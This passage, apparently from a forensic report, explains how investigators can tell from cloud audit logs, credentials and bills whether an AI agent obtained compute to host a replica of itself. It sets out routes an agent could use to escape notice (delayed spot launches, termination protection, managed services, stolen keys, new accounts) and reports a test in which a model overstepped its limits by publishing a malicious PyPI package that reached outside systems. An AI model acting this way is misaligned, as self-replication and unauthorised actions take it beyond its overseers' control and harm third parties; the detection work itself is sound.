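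An encrypted disk can leave an earlier sign that AWS did more than accept the launch. In *Amazon EC2 example two*, 20 seconds after the launch, the log recorded a request to decrypt the disk's key under an identity that included the instance ID, i-81e2f56c. AWS makes this request when the disk is mounted. The request does not prove that the operating system was working, but it is useful when the machine has disappeared and no termination record survives.

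An investigator needs every start and stop to work out how long a machine ran. A machine that runs from 18:00 to 18:20 and again from 09:00 to 09:30 the next morning has run for 50 minutes, although fifteen and a half hours passed between the launch and the last stop. Stopping also clears the machine's memory, so a replica with its own weights would have to load them again.

An instance can terminate without a TerminateInstances event. Someone logged in to it can shut it down from the command line, which deletes the instance if the launch request set the shutdown behaviour to "terminate". AWS can also take back a spot instance. AWS's *Determine whether Amazon EC2 terminated a Spot Instance* identifies the resulting event as BidEvictedEvent, so a search for "terminate" would miss it. If a launch has no matching termination event, the instance may therefore have shut down long ago or may still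 be running.

In the November 2025 campaign, the attackers turned on termination protection for every instance they launched, so the owners had to turn it off before they could delete the machines. The setting could also interfere with automatic clean-up. The log records turning it on as a ModifyInstanceAttribute request. An agent that made the same request after installing a replica would have deliberately made the replica harder to remove, although engineers routinely use the setting to protect important servers.

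### Launches that the agent did not request directly

Agents can obtain compute through services that launch machines on their behalf. A search for RunInstances requests made with the agent's own credential will miss many of these launches.

| Route | Request that starts it | Does a launch event appear in the customer's log? |
|---|---|---|
| Spot instances | RequestSpotInstances, CreateFleet, or RunInstances with a spot option | Yes, though sometimes much later |
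| Auto-scaling group | CreateAutoScalingGroup, or a change to the group's size | Usually, in the name of an AWS service |
| CloudFormation, which builds resources from a template | CreateStack | Usually, in the name of an AWS service |
| Containers on Fargate | RunTask or CreateService | No |
| SageMaker, a managed machine-learning service | CreateTrainingJob or CreateEndpoint | No |
| Restarting a stopped machine | StartInstances | No new RunInstances event |

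A spot request can stay open until AWS is able to fill it. If the caller's maximum price is below the current price, the error code is `SpotMaxPriceTooLow`, and AWS launches nothing but keeps the request open. AWS's *Get the status of a Spot Instance request* says a customer can look up why a request has not yet produced a machine. An agent could request a GPU machine in the evening and receive it overnight, after its own session has ended. AWS (2016) announced that CloudTrail had begun recording spot instance launches and terminations, so the investigator should have both the request and its later result to match.

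For an auto-scaling group, the customer sets a desired number of machines and a maximum. AWS keeps the desired number running, using settings saved in a launch template, and replaces any machines that fail. In the November 2025 campaign, the attackers made two launch templates and 14 groups, with a desired size of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. If all 14 groups had those settings, the attackers requested 280 machines at once and allowed for almost 14,000, far beyond most accounts' quotas.

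Their spot groups targeted GPU and other machine-learning instances, while their ordinary groups used general-purpose machines. They launched machines with their own RunInstances requests only after the groups had launched all they could. An investigator who searched only for RunInstances requests would have found the early dry runs and the last few machines but missed most of the operation. AWS also publishes notices when a fleet, a group of machines launched through a single request, changes state, but AWS's *Monitor and programmatically respond to the events emitted by your EC2 Fleet* says it sends them on a best-effort basis, so a missing notice doesn't show that nothing happened.

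Fargate runs containers on machines that AWS manages. The customer describes a container and AWS finds somewhere to run it, so the customer's log has no RunInstances event. The attackers sometimes created more than 50 container clusters in a single attack. One request that AWS published was for ten copies of a container, each with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. Each copy's memory could hold the files of thousands of OpenClaw-style scaffolds, or several scaffolds with their programs running, but not a large model. It makes sense to count such a container as a machine under the allocation condition, since the provider set aside computing capacity in response to a request.

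SageMaker can also run a model on GPU machines that never appear among the account's EC2 instances. An endpoint is a running model that answers requests, and a separate request, CreateEndpointConfig, specifies the type and number of machines it uses. SageMaker would suit an agent hosting a copy of its weights because the service handles much of the setup. CreateEndpoint returns before the endpoint is ready, so the investigator again needs evidence that the endpoint went into service.

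The simplest way for an agent to obtain compute is to start an existing instance that has been stopped. Companies often leave GPU instances stopped between training jobs. A stopped instance has no guaranteed place on a physical machine, so a restart can fail with `InsufficientInstanceCapacity`. When an agent's `StartInstances` request succeeds, the agent has caused AWS to allocate a physical machine, although an engineer may have created the instance with `RunInstances` months earlier. In AWS's example of a `StartInstances` record, two instances go from `stopped` to `pending`, and both must still reach `running`.

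### Requests for a larger quota

AWS customers usually apply for a larger quota with a RequestServiceQuotaIncrease request, which names the quota and the new value. They can also open a support case. The attackers in the November 2025 campaign only looked up existing quotas with GetServiceQuota, which does not request an increase.

The number in the application can help an investigator estimate how large a model the requested machines could hold. AWS counts most instance quotas in virtual processors, not machines. Its p5.48xlarge has 192 virtual processors and eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The older p4d.24xlarge has 96 virtual processors and, in its standard version, eight GPUs with 40 GB each. Both draw on the same quota, so an increase from zero to 192 would allow one p5.48xlarge or two p4d.24xlarge machines, with 640 GB of GPU memory either way. That is enough for the 500-billion-parameter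 model in the earlier table at one byte per parameter, with 140 GB left over.

An application for a quota increase is evidence that somebody tried to remove an obstacle to renting machines. Applying is not itself an attempt to rent one, and approval does not allocate any machines. A refused application can still matter in a safety test, because it shows how far an agent went before the provider stopped it. The application does not establish why the agent wanted more machines, since a machine-learning team would apply for the same increase. The investigator should also check what happened after an approval. If an engineer launched a machine a week later, the agent's application made the launch possible, but the decision to launch was the engineer's.

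### Google Cloud and Azure

The other large providers keep similar records under different names. Exact names can vary with the version of the service a program uses.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | CloudTrail | Cloud Audit Logs | Activity log |
| Launch | RunInstances | compute.instances.insert | Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/write |
| Type of machine | `instanceType` | `machineType` | `vmSize` |
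| No permission | `UnauthorizedOperation` | `PERMISSION_DENIED` | `AuthorizationFailed` |
| Quota exceeded | `VcpuLimitExceeded` | `QUOTA_EXCEEDED` | `QuotaExceeded` or `OperationNotAllowed` |
| No machine free | `InsufficientInstanceCapacity` | `ZONE_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED` | `AllocationFailed` or `SkuNotAvailable` |
| Group of machines | CreateAutoScalingGroup | compute.instanceGroupManagers.insert | Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachineScaleSets/write |
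| Deletion | TerminateInstances | compute.instances.delete | Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/delete |

Google usually writes two log entries for a launch, one when it accepts the request and another when the operation finishes. A shortage of machines may appear only in the second entry. Customers add GPUs separately to some Google machine types, so the machine type alone may not show that the customer requested a GPU.

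Azure uses the same "write" operation to create a machine and to change an existing one, so ten write events might be ten launches or ten edits to a single machine. Each operation can also produce several entries as it goes from started to succeeded or failed, so the investigator has to group the entries by operation before counting.

### A mining case and what a replica would change

When cryptocurrency miners take other people's computing power, their launches look much like those of an AI agent seeking compute for a copy of itself. AWS's *Incident response guide for AWS CloudTrail investigations – Part 1* (2026) describes one such case. A company's finance team notices a jump in its EC2 charges in the us-east-1 region. Investigators find a CloudFormation stack (a set of resources built from one template) named CRYPTO that nobody at the company remembers creating. The stack contains EC2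 instances running in the company's production network.

The guide includes the CreateStack record, dated 23 September 2025 at 18:07:12 UTC. The intruder's session had begun 50 seconds earlier, without multi-factor authentication, and the commands came from CloudShell, a command line inside the AWS website. AWS concludes from the short interval that the intruder had prepared a script in advance. The request also specified which parts of the company's network to use, which AWS takes as a sign of earlier reconnaissance.

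CloudFormation returns a stack identifier when it begins to build a stack, and the build can still fail and be rolled back. AWS's notes on the record nevertheless treat the identifier in the response as confirmation that the stack was "successfully created". The guide reproduces no RunInstances record. In this case, the running instances that investigators found, together with the charges, established the launches, and the CreateStack record linked those instances to the intruder's session. From the CreateStack record alone, nobody could have ruled out that the stack failed before any machine started.

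The record printed in the guide may come from a re-creation, although the guide presents the case as a real-world scenario. The role is called WSParticipantRole and its session name is Participant, which look like names from a training workshop. The method is still sound, but the case is weaker evidence of how intruders behave than the November 2025 campaign is.

The investigators next examined the template for machine types, firewall rules, disk images and any startup script that fetched mining software. They searched the rest of the session for other actions, such as creating users or access keys. They also multiplied each machine's hours by its price, looked for similar stacks in other regions, and compared outgoing connections with the known addresses of mining pools, the services through which miners combine their work.

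If an agent had used the same stack to host a model, much of the evidence would have been the same. The finance team would have seen a similar jump in charges, the CreateStack record would have had the same form, and the launch events would have had the same fields. The machine type might also have been the same, because miners use GPUs too, as the spot groups in the November 2025 campaign show. The name CRYPTO would be weak evidence of mining, since an agent could have chosen it just as easily.

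The template and the network traffic would probably both have differed. A startup script for a replica with its own weights would install an inference server and fetch a very large file. A miner exchanges small messages with a pool for as long as it runs, while such a replica might download more than 100 GB at the start and then communicate very little. A scaffold-only replica would be harder to tell from a miner by traffic volume, but it would connect to a company that hosts models. The guide adds that connections to anything other than a mining pool would suggest a second use for the machines, so finding a miner would not rule out a replica on the same instance.

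## Accounts, credentials and who made the request

A launch record can establish that AWS allocated a machine, but the authorship condition also requires that the agent's own action caused the allocation. The record's caller fields identify the credential that signed the request, but several people and programs may be able to use that credential.

### How a log identifies the caller

AWS puts most of these details in a block called `userIdentity`. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists the types of caller, three of which come up often in launches. `Root` is the login that owns the account. `IAMUser` is a named login inside the account, which may belong to a person or a program. `AssumedRole` means the caller had taken on a role, a set of permissions that AWS grants by issuing a temporary credential.

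| Field | What it contains | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `arn` | The full name of the user or role | Many people and programs can share a role |
| `accessKeyId` | The identifier of the key that signed the request | AWS sometimes leaves it blank |
| `principalId` | For a temporary credential, an identifier ending in the session name | The caller often chooses the session name |
| `creationDate` | When AWS issued the temporary credential | Somebody else may have used the credential later |
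| `mfaAuthenticated` | Whether the user also confirmed the login with a second device | A program can work in a session that a person confirmed |
| `sourceIPAddress` | The internet address the request came from | A whole office can share one address |
| `userAgent` | A description of the software that sent the request | The caller can change it |
| `invokedBy` | The AWS service that made the request | Absent unless a service made it |

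Suppose an engineer keeps an access key on a laptop and types a launch command at 10:00. A coding agent on the laptop runs the same command at 10:05, and a scheduled script runs it at 10:10. The three launch records could all contain the same user, key, IP address and software. An intruder who copied the key would probably have a different IP address, unless they were working through the laptop.

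An AI agent that runs commands will often use the AWS command-line program, as an engineer would, so the user agent field may not reveal that an AI made the request. The program adds a session ID to this field, which may help an investigator group related commands. However, Classmethod's *Trying Out Disabling the Session ID with the AWS CLI Environment Variable* (2026) reports that a version released on 31 July 2026 lets users turn the session ID off.

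### Telling an agent from a person, a script or an intruder

The best evidence of who made the request usually comes from outside the cloud account. Many scaffolds keep a transcript of each command the agent ran and the reply it received. If a transcript shows a launch command, and the reply includes the instance identifier that CloudTrail recorded in the same second, the request almost certainly came through that scaffold. The timing matters because anyone with permission to list the account's machines could look up the identifier later. A model's claim that it launched a machine is much weaker evidence.

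A fixed script tends to send the same requests in the same order each time. If the caller gets a capacity error, tries a smaller machine, gets a permission error and then looks for another role, a person or an agent is probably choosing the steps, but the pattern doesn't show which. An agent can also write and run a script, and then the requests look mechanical even though the agent caused the launch.

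Companies can make it easier to tell who made a request by giving each agent a credential that nobody else uses. A launch under that credential would point to the agent rather than an engineer, but it would not rule out an intruder who stole the credential or an operator who used it by hand.

### How providers mark requests from AI agents

Some providers now mark requests that arrive through their own AI tools. Amazon Q Developer, AWS's programming assistant, adds a marker to the user-agent string when it uses the AWS command line. According to AWS (2025), the assistant's command-line tool and its code editor version have different markers, and customers can write rules that let marked requests read data but not change anything. Because the marker is part of the user-agent string, requests that an agent sends with other software won't carry it.

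AWS also runs servers that give agents access to its services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. When a request passes through one of these servers, AWS attaches two labels that access rules can check. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` has the value "true", and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name. The labels show the route a request took, although AWS presents them as a way to tell AI-driven actions from human ones. An agent with an ordinary access key can send the same launch request straight to EC2, without either label.

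The labels may also be missing from the log. AWS includes such information only in event data stores (searchable collections of log records) that the customer has configured to hold it, not in the ordinary event history.

An investigator can learn more from the MCP server's own records. AWS's sample record of a tool call includes the reply, a session ID and an exact copy of the parameters the agent sent, so if an agent launched a machine this way, the investigator could read the request as the agent wrote it. AWS can also record the sign-in a user made to authorise the agent's program, and later calls carry a reference to that sign-in. However, the sample record is a "data event", and CloudTrail trails usually omit data events unless the customer turns them on.

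Microsoft's identity service, Entra, lets companies register agents as a separate kind of identity. The `agentType` property in its audit log shows whether an event involved an agent identity, and Microsoft provides an "Is Agent" filter for sign-ins. According to another Microsoft page, audit logs do not distinguish agent identities by default. The two pages probably describe different versions of the log, so an investigator shouldn't treat a missing property in an old record as evidence that a human acted. The value `notAgentic` describes only the registered identity, so an agent using an employee's password would also be recorded as `notAgentic`.

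Google goes further by tying an agent's credential to the place where the agent runs. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the agent's access tokens normally work only from that environment, so a thief cannot use them elsewhere. Customers can switch off this restriction. If the customer has turned on logging, the log shows both the agent and the user when the agent acts for a user, and only the agent when it acts on its own authority. This is the strongest of these arrangements for attributing a launch, but the identity belongs to a deployment. If an operator replaced the agent's code with a simple script, the log entries would appear under the same name.

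### From a long-lived key to a launch

Many launches involve more than one credential. A program might use a long-lived key to take on a role, then launch the machine with the role's temporary credential. AWS calls the request for a role AssumeRole. The following invented example has two roles.

| Time | Request | Signed with | New identifier in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | AssumeRole, for the role `build` | Long-lived key of the user `ci-agent` | Temporary key A |
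| 09:00:04 | AssumeRole, for the role `gpu-admin` | Temporary key A | Temporary key B |
| 09:00:09 | RunInstances | Temporary key B | The instance identifier |

An investigator reads the table from the bottom up. The launch record contains key B, so the next step is to find the AssumeRole record whose response contains key B. The request in that record used key A, which leads back to `ci-agent`. If AWS left the key identifier blank, the investigator can try to match the role, the session name and the time AWS issued the credential. This is less certain when many programs take on the same role within a few seconds.

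An administrator can make the search easier by requiring callers to give a source identity, a name that stays with the session when it moves from one role to another. Red Canary, a security company, followed a source identity through two roles to the original user without having to match access keys. CloudTrail includes a source identity only if somebody set one. Even a complete chain leads only to a credential, so in the example the investigator would still need to establish that an agent was using the `ci-agent` key at nine o'clock.

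A chain can also cross between accounts. According to AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail*, the request for the temporary credential appears in the logs of both the caller's account and the account that owns the role. The caller then uses the credential in the second account, and the first account's log may not include those later calls. A company that checks only its own log might therefore see its agent take on a role in an outside account but miss the launch there.

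If an AWS service made the launch request, the `invokedBy` field identifies the service. For a machine in an auto-scaling group, the investigator then has to find the earlier request that created or enlarged the group and trace the credential used to make it.

The chain may continue after the launch. If the launch request attached a role to the new machine, programs on the machine can obtain temporary credentials whose session name is the instance identifier. A later request with that session name, sent from the machine's address, is good evidence that a program was running there. The request is also relevant to the control condition, for which the launch record alone provides little evidence.

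### Four ways an agent can come to hold a credential

A launch record may look the same whether the agent had permission to rent a machine or had stolen the credential. An investigator therefore needs to find out how the agent got the credential.

| How the agent got access | Identity in the launch record | Best evidence of how it got access |
|---|---|---|
| Its operator supplied a credential for renting the machine | The operator's user or role | The agent's instructions |
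| Its operator supplied a credential for another task | The operator's user or role | The instructions, compared with what the agent did |
| It found or stole a credential | The victim's user or role | The agent's transcript, and logs from the place where it found the credential |
| It opened an account | Often `Root`, or a user created later | The provider's sign-up records |

Authorship and control can both hold in all four cases. The cases differ in what the operator or the account's owner had allowed, and an access policy isn't enough to establish that. Suppose a company gives an agent a key for updating its website, and the key also permits GPU launches because an engineer copied an old policy. If the agent uses the key to rent a GPU machine, AWS will accept the request without an error. The company would have to compare the launch with the agent's instructions to see that the launch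 had nothing to do with the website.

An agent may also pick up credentials during its work, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face access tokens. The log of a request made with such a token points first to the token's owner, who may know nothing about the request. The agent's transcript, if it exists, may show when the agent opened a file containing the token or otherwise received it.

How the agent got access also affects how somebody can stop it. The owner of a stolen key can disable it, but a temporary credential obtained with that key may still work until it expires, and machines already launched keep running. If the agent opened the account itself, there is no ordinary owner to notice the launch or cancel the key, and the provider may be the only one who can intervene.

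### A stolen role and a hosted model

Part 2 of AWS's incident guide describes a credential theft that ended in the use of an AI model. A company's web application had a flaw that let outsiders make the server send requests for them. The application ran on an EC2 instance with a role called `webdev`. An intruder used the flaw to reach the instance's metadata service, an internal service that gives programs on the instance its temporary credentials. An older version of that service returned the credentials in reply to a basic request.

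The guide prints four records from 22 September 2025.

| Time (UTC) | Request | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:53:49 | Create a user called "adm1n" | us-east-1 | AWS refused permission |
| 15:59:29 | Log in to the AWS website | us-east-1 | Success, without a second proof of identity |
| 17:20:00 | List the available AI models | us-east-2 | Accepted |
| 17:25:48 | Send a prompt to Amazon Nova Pro | us-east-2 | 944 tokens in and 126 out |

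The model requests went to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. All four records include the `webdev` role and have the web server's identifier as the session name, so they identify a machine and not a person. The `ec2RoleDelivery` field shows that the credential came from the older metadata service. The failed request came from the AWS command line on Windows, and the login came from a web browser. A web application wouldn't normally use either to contact AWS, which suggests that somebody had taken the server's credential elsewhere.

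These records do not show whether a human logged in. An AI agent that can control a browser could have produced the same login record as a person. The browser is also easy to misidentify. AWS's commentary calls it Chrome, but the user agent ends in "Edg/140.0.0.0", the marker for Microsoft Edge.

The company confirmed that the web application had no business reason to use Bedrock, although the application's role permitted it. An agent that found the same credential could have obtained a model for a scaffold-only replica without an account at a separate model company, but it would still have needed a machine to run the scaffold. The printed records show no machine launch, and Bedrock doesn't assign the customer a machine when it answers an ordinary prompt, so this intruder did not meet the allocation condition.

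The token counts show that the model answered, but not what the intruder asked. AWS saves prompts and replies only if the customer has turned on a separate setting, model invocation logging. If the company in this scenario had left it off, nobody could recover the text from Bedrock afterwards. One exchange of 1,070 tokens could have been a person testing access or an agent's first step.

### The usage log of a hosted model

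For a scaffold-only replica, the decisive record is usually the usage log of the company that runs its model. The cloud provider's records might show only a small machine connecting to the internet, as many ordinary servers do. The usage log typically links each request to an API key, a time, a model and a number of tokens. The company may also have the address of the machine that sent the request and, depending on its settings and policies, the text.

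Input sizes can help identify an agent even without the text. An agent usually sends the model its history at every step, so the input grows during a task. One session might have inputs of 5,000, 5,600 and 6,300 tokens, each followed by a short reply. For a program that sorts unrelated customer emails, input sizes would go up and down. Agents shorten their histories from time to time, and some services count repeated text separately, so an investigator should look at a whole session.

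With the text of the requests, the investigator can look for the copy. Suppose an agent's requests come from one address until 02:00, when it launches a small server. At 02:09, requests with the same instructions and notes start coming from the server's address, while the original agent's requests continue from the old one. If the two histories are identical up to the launch and then diverge, the usage log is strong evidence of a working replica, because it shows that the copy was receiving answers as well as installed. If requests from the old address stop at 02:09, the agent may have moved without leaving a second copy behind.

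This comparison can fail in several ways. Two machines may reach the internet through the same address, and a reseller that passes requests to the model company may hide the original address. A rise in the total for a key is weak evidence by itself, since the original agent may have had more work. If the replica has a different API key, the customer's usage page for the old key won't show the replica's requests, and the model company may be the only party able to search other accounts for matching text.

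### Opening an account

When an agent opens its own cloud account, the provider's sign-up records contain the most useful identifying details, and the customer's audit log is much less informative. According to AWS, CloudTrail is on from the creation of the account. The log doesn't include a copy of the sign-up form, and it lists a request by the new account's owner as `Root` with an account number.

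An outside investigator will usually need the provider's cooperation or a legal order to get the sign-up details. Those details may lead to other companies, such as an email service with records of when somebody opened the mailbox, or a phone company with records of who rents the number. But a disposable mailbox may not identify anyone, and a genuine identity document may belong to someone whose details the agent used. The internet address used at sign-up could be the best link to the agent if it matches the environment where the agent was running and the sign-up time fits the agent's transcript.

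An agent working inside a company may be able to open a cloud account without most of the usual sign-up steps. AWS lets a customer with many accounts manage them as an organisation and add another with a CreateAccount request. The new account needs its own email address, but the organisation pays its bills. The request appears in the audit log of the organisation's main account, so the customer can see this kind of account opening.

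### The account that Mythos 5 opened

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 opened an account with an online service during a security test. Anthropic disclosed the case on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The company had asked the model to break into a fictional firm's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It had also told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

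The model found setup instructions for the fictional firm's employees that included installing a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the firm's systems to install it. To publish, it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the email services it tried required a phone number.

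A later assessment by Anthropic describes the sequence in a transcript of 1,881 actions. The model tried many email providers between about actions 85 and 300, then spent much of the time until action 560 looking for a phone number. When it found no free one, it tried and failed to use credentials for online payment processors and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number. It eventually found a free, disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, registered the account and published the package at around action 1,400.

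The model obtained a PyPI account as a step towards solving the exercise, but it did not obtain compute as the six conditions define it. PyPI distributes software and does not rent out machines. The package ran on 15 systems belonging to other people before PyPI removed it, but no cloud provider had allocated those systems to the model, and Anthropic reports that the model did not copy itself out of the test.

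The phone number requirement was an obstacle, but the model got around it by finding a free mailbox service that didn't ask for one. Cloud accounts commonly require a payment method as well, and the model failed to obtain money. This failure is weak evidence about whether such a model could open a cloud account, because it comes from a single run and the model no longer needed money once it had found the free mailbox.

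The case also shows how heavily investigators depend on the developer's transcripts. PyPI presumably had an email address and some record of the connection, but neither would identify Claude. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the disclosure had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. A fourth was found in August in transcripts that the search had not covered.

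A transcript is less reliable as evidence of what the model believed than of what it did. Anthropic first reported that Mythos 5 had thought PyPI was part of a simulation, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was. In the later assessment, Anthropic was no longer confident of this, having found that the model had explained away strong evidence that PyPI was real. An investigator could still establish how the model got the account from the actions in the transcript.

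### Rules on checking who the customer is

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, a practice known as "know your customer" or KYC. In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar rule for cloud computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The US government would require providers to identify customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. A scheme with that threshold would miss most replicas, because running a model takes far less computing power than developing one.

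An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud providers, and an order of October 2023 added reporting duties for the training of large AI models. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule to implement both. It would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, for existing accounts as well as new ones.

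The rule has not taken effect. President Trump repealed the 2023 order in January 2025, but the requirement to propose identity checks came from the earlier order. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from a company with a commercial interest in identity checks, also describes the final version as unpublished. US providers therefore still largely decide for themselves how strictly to check new customers, apart from duties under other laws such as sanctions.

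Congress has since taken up the related question of export controls. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that cloud companies have relied for nearly twenty years on the interpretation that providing computing power over the internet is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government restrict remote access to controlled technology such as advanced AI chips. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). It was still before Congress on 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

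The law firm Crowell & Moring expects companies to need more customer verification and better records of individual transactions, particularly for customers with possible ties to China. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version's definition would cover a customer who rents machines directly but not one who trains a model on a managed platform.

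Stricter identity checks would mainly affect an agent that tries to open an account for itself. They could force it to borrow or forge a person's identity, and they would give investigators better records if it managed to open the account. They would do little about an agent that uses its operator's account or a stolen key, because the provider would already have verified the account's owner.

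## Bills and payment records

Providers charge for a machine regardless of which credential launched it. If an intruder launches instances in a region whose log the owner never reads, the running time still appears on the owner's bill. Bills are therefore a second source of evidence that a provider allocated a machine, and often the easiest way to find out how long it ran.

### How running time becomes a line item

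AWS measures how long each instance runs, sorts that time into categories and multiplies it by a rate. If the customer has set up a Cost and Usage Report, AWS delivers the results to the customer's storage. According to AWS, the report has a line item for each combination of product, usage type and operation. For example, the product could be EC2, the usage type one kind of GPU instance in Oregon, and the operation running an instance. The customer chooses whether the report totals usage by the hour, day or month.

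The customer also decides whether the report lists machines separately. AWS's page on the current version, *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0*, describes a setting that adds a column of resource identifiers. Without that column, ten GPU instances that each ran for an hour look the same in a daily report as one instance that ran for ten hours. An investigator needs to tell these cases apart to add up the GPU memory available to a replica.

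AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* explains that billing data is monthly and doesn't cover individual resources, while Cost Explorer, a tool for analysing costs, can break costs down by hour and by resource. The invoice alone may therefore show that an account paid for GPU time, but not which machine used it.

### Reading one GPU row

Suppose an agent launches a p5.48xlarge, an AWS instance with eight 80 GB GPUs, and the machine runs from 14:02 to 14:13 on 14 September 2026. The main columns of an hourly report might look like this, at an assumed price of $40 an hour. The column names come from AWS's *Line item details*.

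| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `lineItem/ResourceId` | i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890 | The instance |
| `lineItem/UsageType` | USW2-BoxUsage:p5.48xlarge | A p5.48xlarge in Oregon |
| `lineItem/Operation` | RunInstances | Running an EC2 instance |
| `lineItem/UsageStartDate` | 2026-09-14T14:00:00Z | Start of the hour that the row covers |
| `lineItem/UsageEndDate` | 2026-09-14T15:00:00Z | End of that hour |
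| `lineItem/UsageAmount` | 0.1833 | Hours of use, here 11 minutes |
| `lineItem/UnblendedRate` | 40.00 | Dollars per hour |
| `lineItem/UnblendedCost` | 7.33 | The charge in dollars |
| `lineItem/LineItemType` | Usage | Use at the ordinary on-demand price |
| `lineItem/UsageAccountId` | 111122223333 | The account that used the machine |

The start and end dates mark the hour that the row covers, not when the machine started and stopped. The row would be identical if the machine had run from 14:40 to 14:51. A run from 14:55 to 15:06 would produce two rows, one for five minutes and one for six.

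The operation column can also mislead, because `RunInstances` is the name of a launch request but in a bill describes a kind of use. The same value appears if somebody restarted an old instance with a `StartInstances` request or an auto-scaling group launched a new one, so the row is not evidence of how the machine started running.

A separate column gives the unit. Eightlake's *AWS Cost and Usage Report Documentation*, a third-party guide, lists hours, seconds and GB-months among its sample values. A GB-month is one gigabyte stored for a month, so a row in that unit covers storage rather than a running machine.

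Google Cloud and Azure offer similar reports. The names below can vary with the type of account and the version of the report.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | `ResourceId` | `resource.name` | `ResourceId` |
| Type of use | `UsageType` | `sku.description` | `MeterName` |
| Period | `UsageStartDate`, `UsageEndDate` | `usage_start_time`, `usage_end_time` | `Date` |
| Amount | `UsageAmount` | `usage.amount` | `Quantity` |
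| Charge | `UnblendedCost` | `cost` | `CostInBillingCurrency` |
| Kind of charge | `LineItemType` | `cost_type` | `ChargeType` |

Google often bills a machine's processors, memory and GPUs on separate rows, so three rows may describe one machine. Azure's rows usually cover a whole day, which makes it harder to match a short run to a particular launch.

### What a bill adds to a launch log

A launch record shows an instance in the pending state. AWS starts charging for an ordinary instance only when it is running, so a row in the bill with a positive number of hours is good evidence that the instance got past pending.

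One billing report can cover every region and service in an account. It can include charges for a SageMaker endpoint or a Fargate container, although neither appears as a RunInstances event in the customer's audit log. An investigator can start with the bill, check for types of machine the company doesn't normally use, and then look up any instance identifiers in the audit log.

Bills are most useful for showing how long a machine ran. Suppose the log contains a launch at 14:02 and no termination event, perhaps because someone shut the machine down from inside. If the hourly report lists 58 minutes in the first hour, 60 in each of the next two and 15 in the fourth, the machine probably stopped at about 17:15. If it stopped and started again, the total running time is still right, but the stopping time could be wrong.

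### What a bill omits

The EC2 row shows the account that used the machine but not the caller who requested it. A company can partly fix this by turning on `aws:createdBy`, a label that AWS applies to many new resources and can include in cost reports. The label identifies a user or role, so it has the same weakness as the caller fields in an audit log.

AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026) that customers could break down the cost of requests to models hosted on Bedrock by caller. If customers turn the feature on, AWS says, a new column, `line_item_iam_principal`, contains the user or role that made the requests. For the stolen `webdev` role, the column would have shown the cost of a language model next to the role of a web server that had no reason to use one. If a scaffold-only replica gets its model from Bedrock, this entry may reveal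 more than the charge for its machine.

A GPU row in a bill also doesn't show what the machine ran or how heavily it used the GPU. To find out whether the GPU was busy, an investigator needs monitoring data from the machine or, failing that, records of its network traffic.

### The cost of 11 minutes, a day and a month

The calculation is simple:

charge = number of machines × hours × hourly rate

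The rate depends on the provider and the date. The p5.48xlarge uses H100 GPUs. *io.net Agent Cloud*, a May 2026 post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure, lists an H100 at $4.50 to $5.50 an hour on AWS and $1.20 to $1.80 on Akash, where independent owners rent out their hardware. The post gives no source for these figures, so in a real case the rate on the bill is a better guide. The table uses the middle of each range.

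| Running time | One H100 on Akash, at $1.50 an hour | One H100 on AWS, at $5 an hour | Eight H100s on AWS, at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | $0.28 | $0.92 | $7.33 |
| 24 hours | $36 | $120 | $960 |
| 30 days | $1,080 | $3,600 | $28,800 |

Eleven minutes is not long enough to download Palisade's 119 GB of weights at one gigabit per second. At ten gigabits per second, the download would leave just over nine minutes to install the server, load the model and run it. A charge for 11 minutes could therefore be for a brief test of a replica, but a lasting replica would have needed another machine.

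A day is long enough to install a replica and give it some work, even over a fairly slow connection, but a forgotten machine might also run for about a day before somebody checks the account. A month of charges for eight GPUs is better evidence that the machine had lasting support, because someone must have either paid the $28,800 or failed to notice the charges.

The size of a charge can be misleading if the record doesn't give the machine type. A $120 bill could be for one H100 for a day or eight for three hours. Only the eight-GPU machine could hold a 122-billion-parameter model in GPU memory at 2 bytes per parameter.

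Small charges are harder to dismiss when a replica may consist only of the scaffold, which can run on a small server. At an illustrative price of one cent an hour, such a server costs $7.20 for 30 days, slightly less than the eight-GPU machine costs for 11 minutes.

### Machines that add little or nothing to the total

A machine can run for hours without raising the total on an invoice if the customer has promotional credits or has paid in advance for a certain amount of computing. The line-item type shows which kind of charge each row of the billing record contains.

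| Line-item type | What the row contains | Does an EC2 row of this type show that a machine ran? |
|---|---|---|
| `Usage` | Use at the on-demand price | Yes, if the usage type is a running instance |
| `DiscountedUsage` | Use covered by a reservation | Yes |
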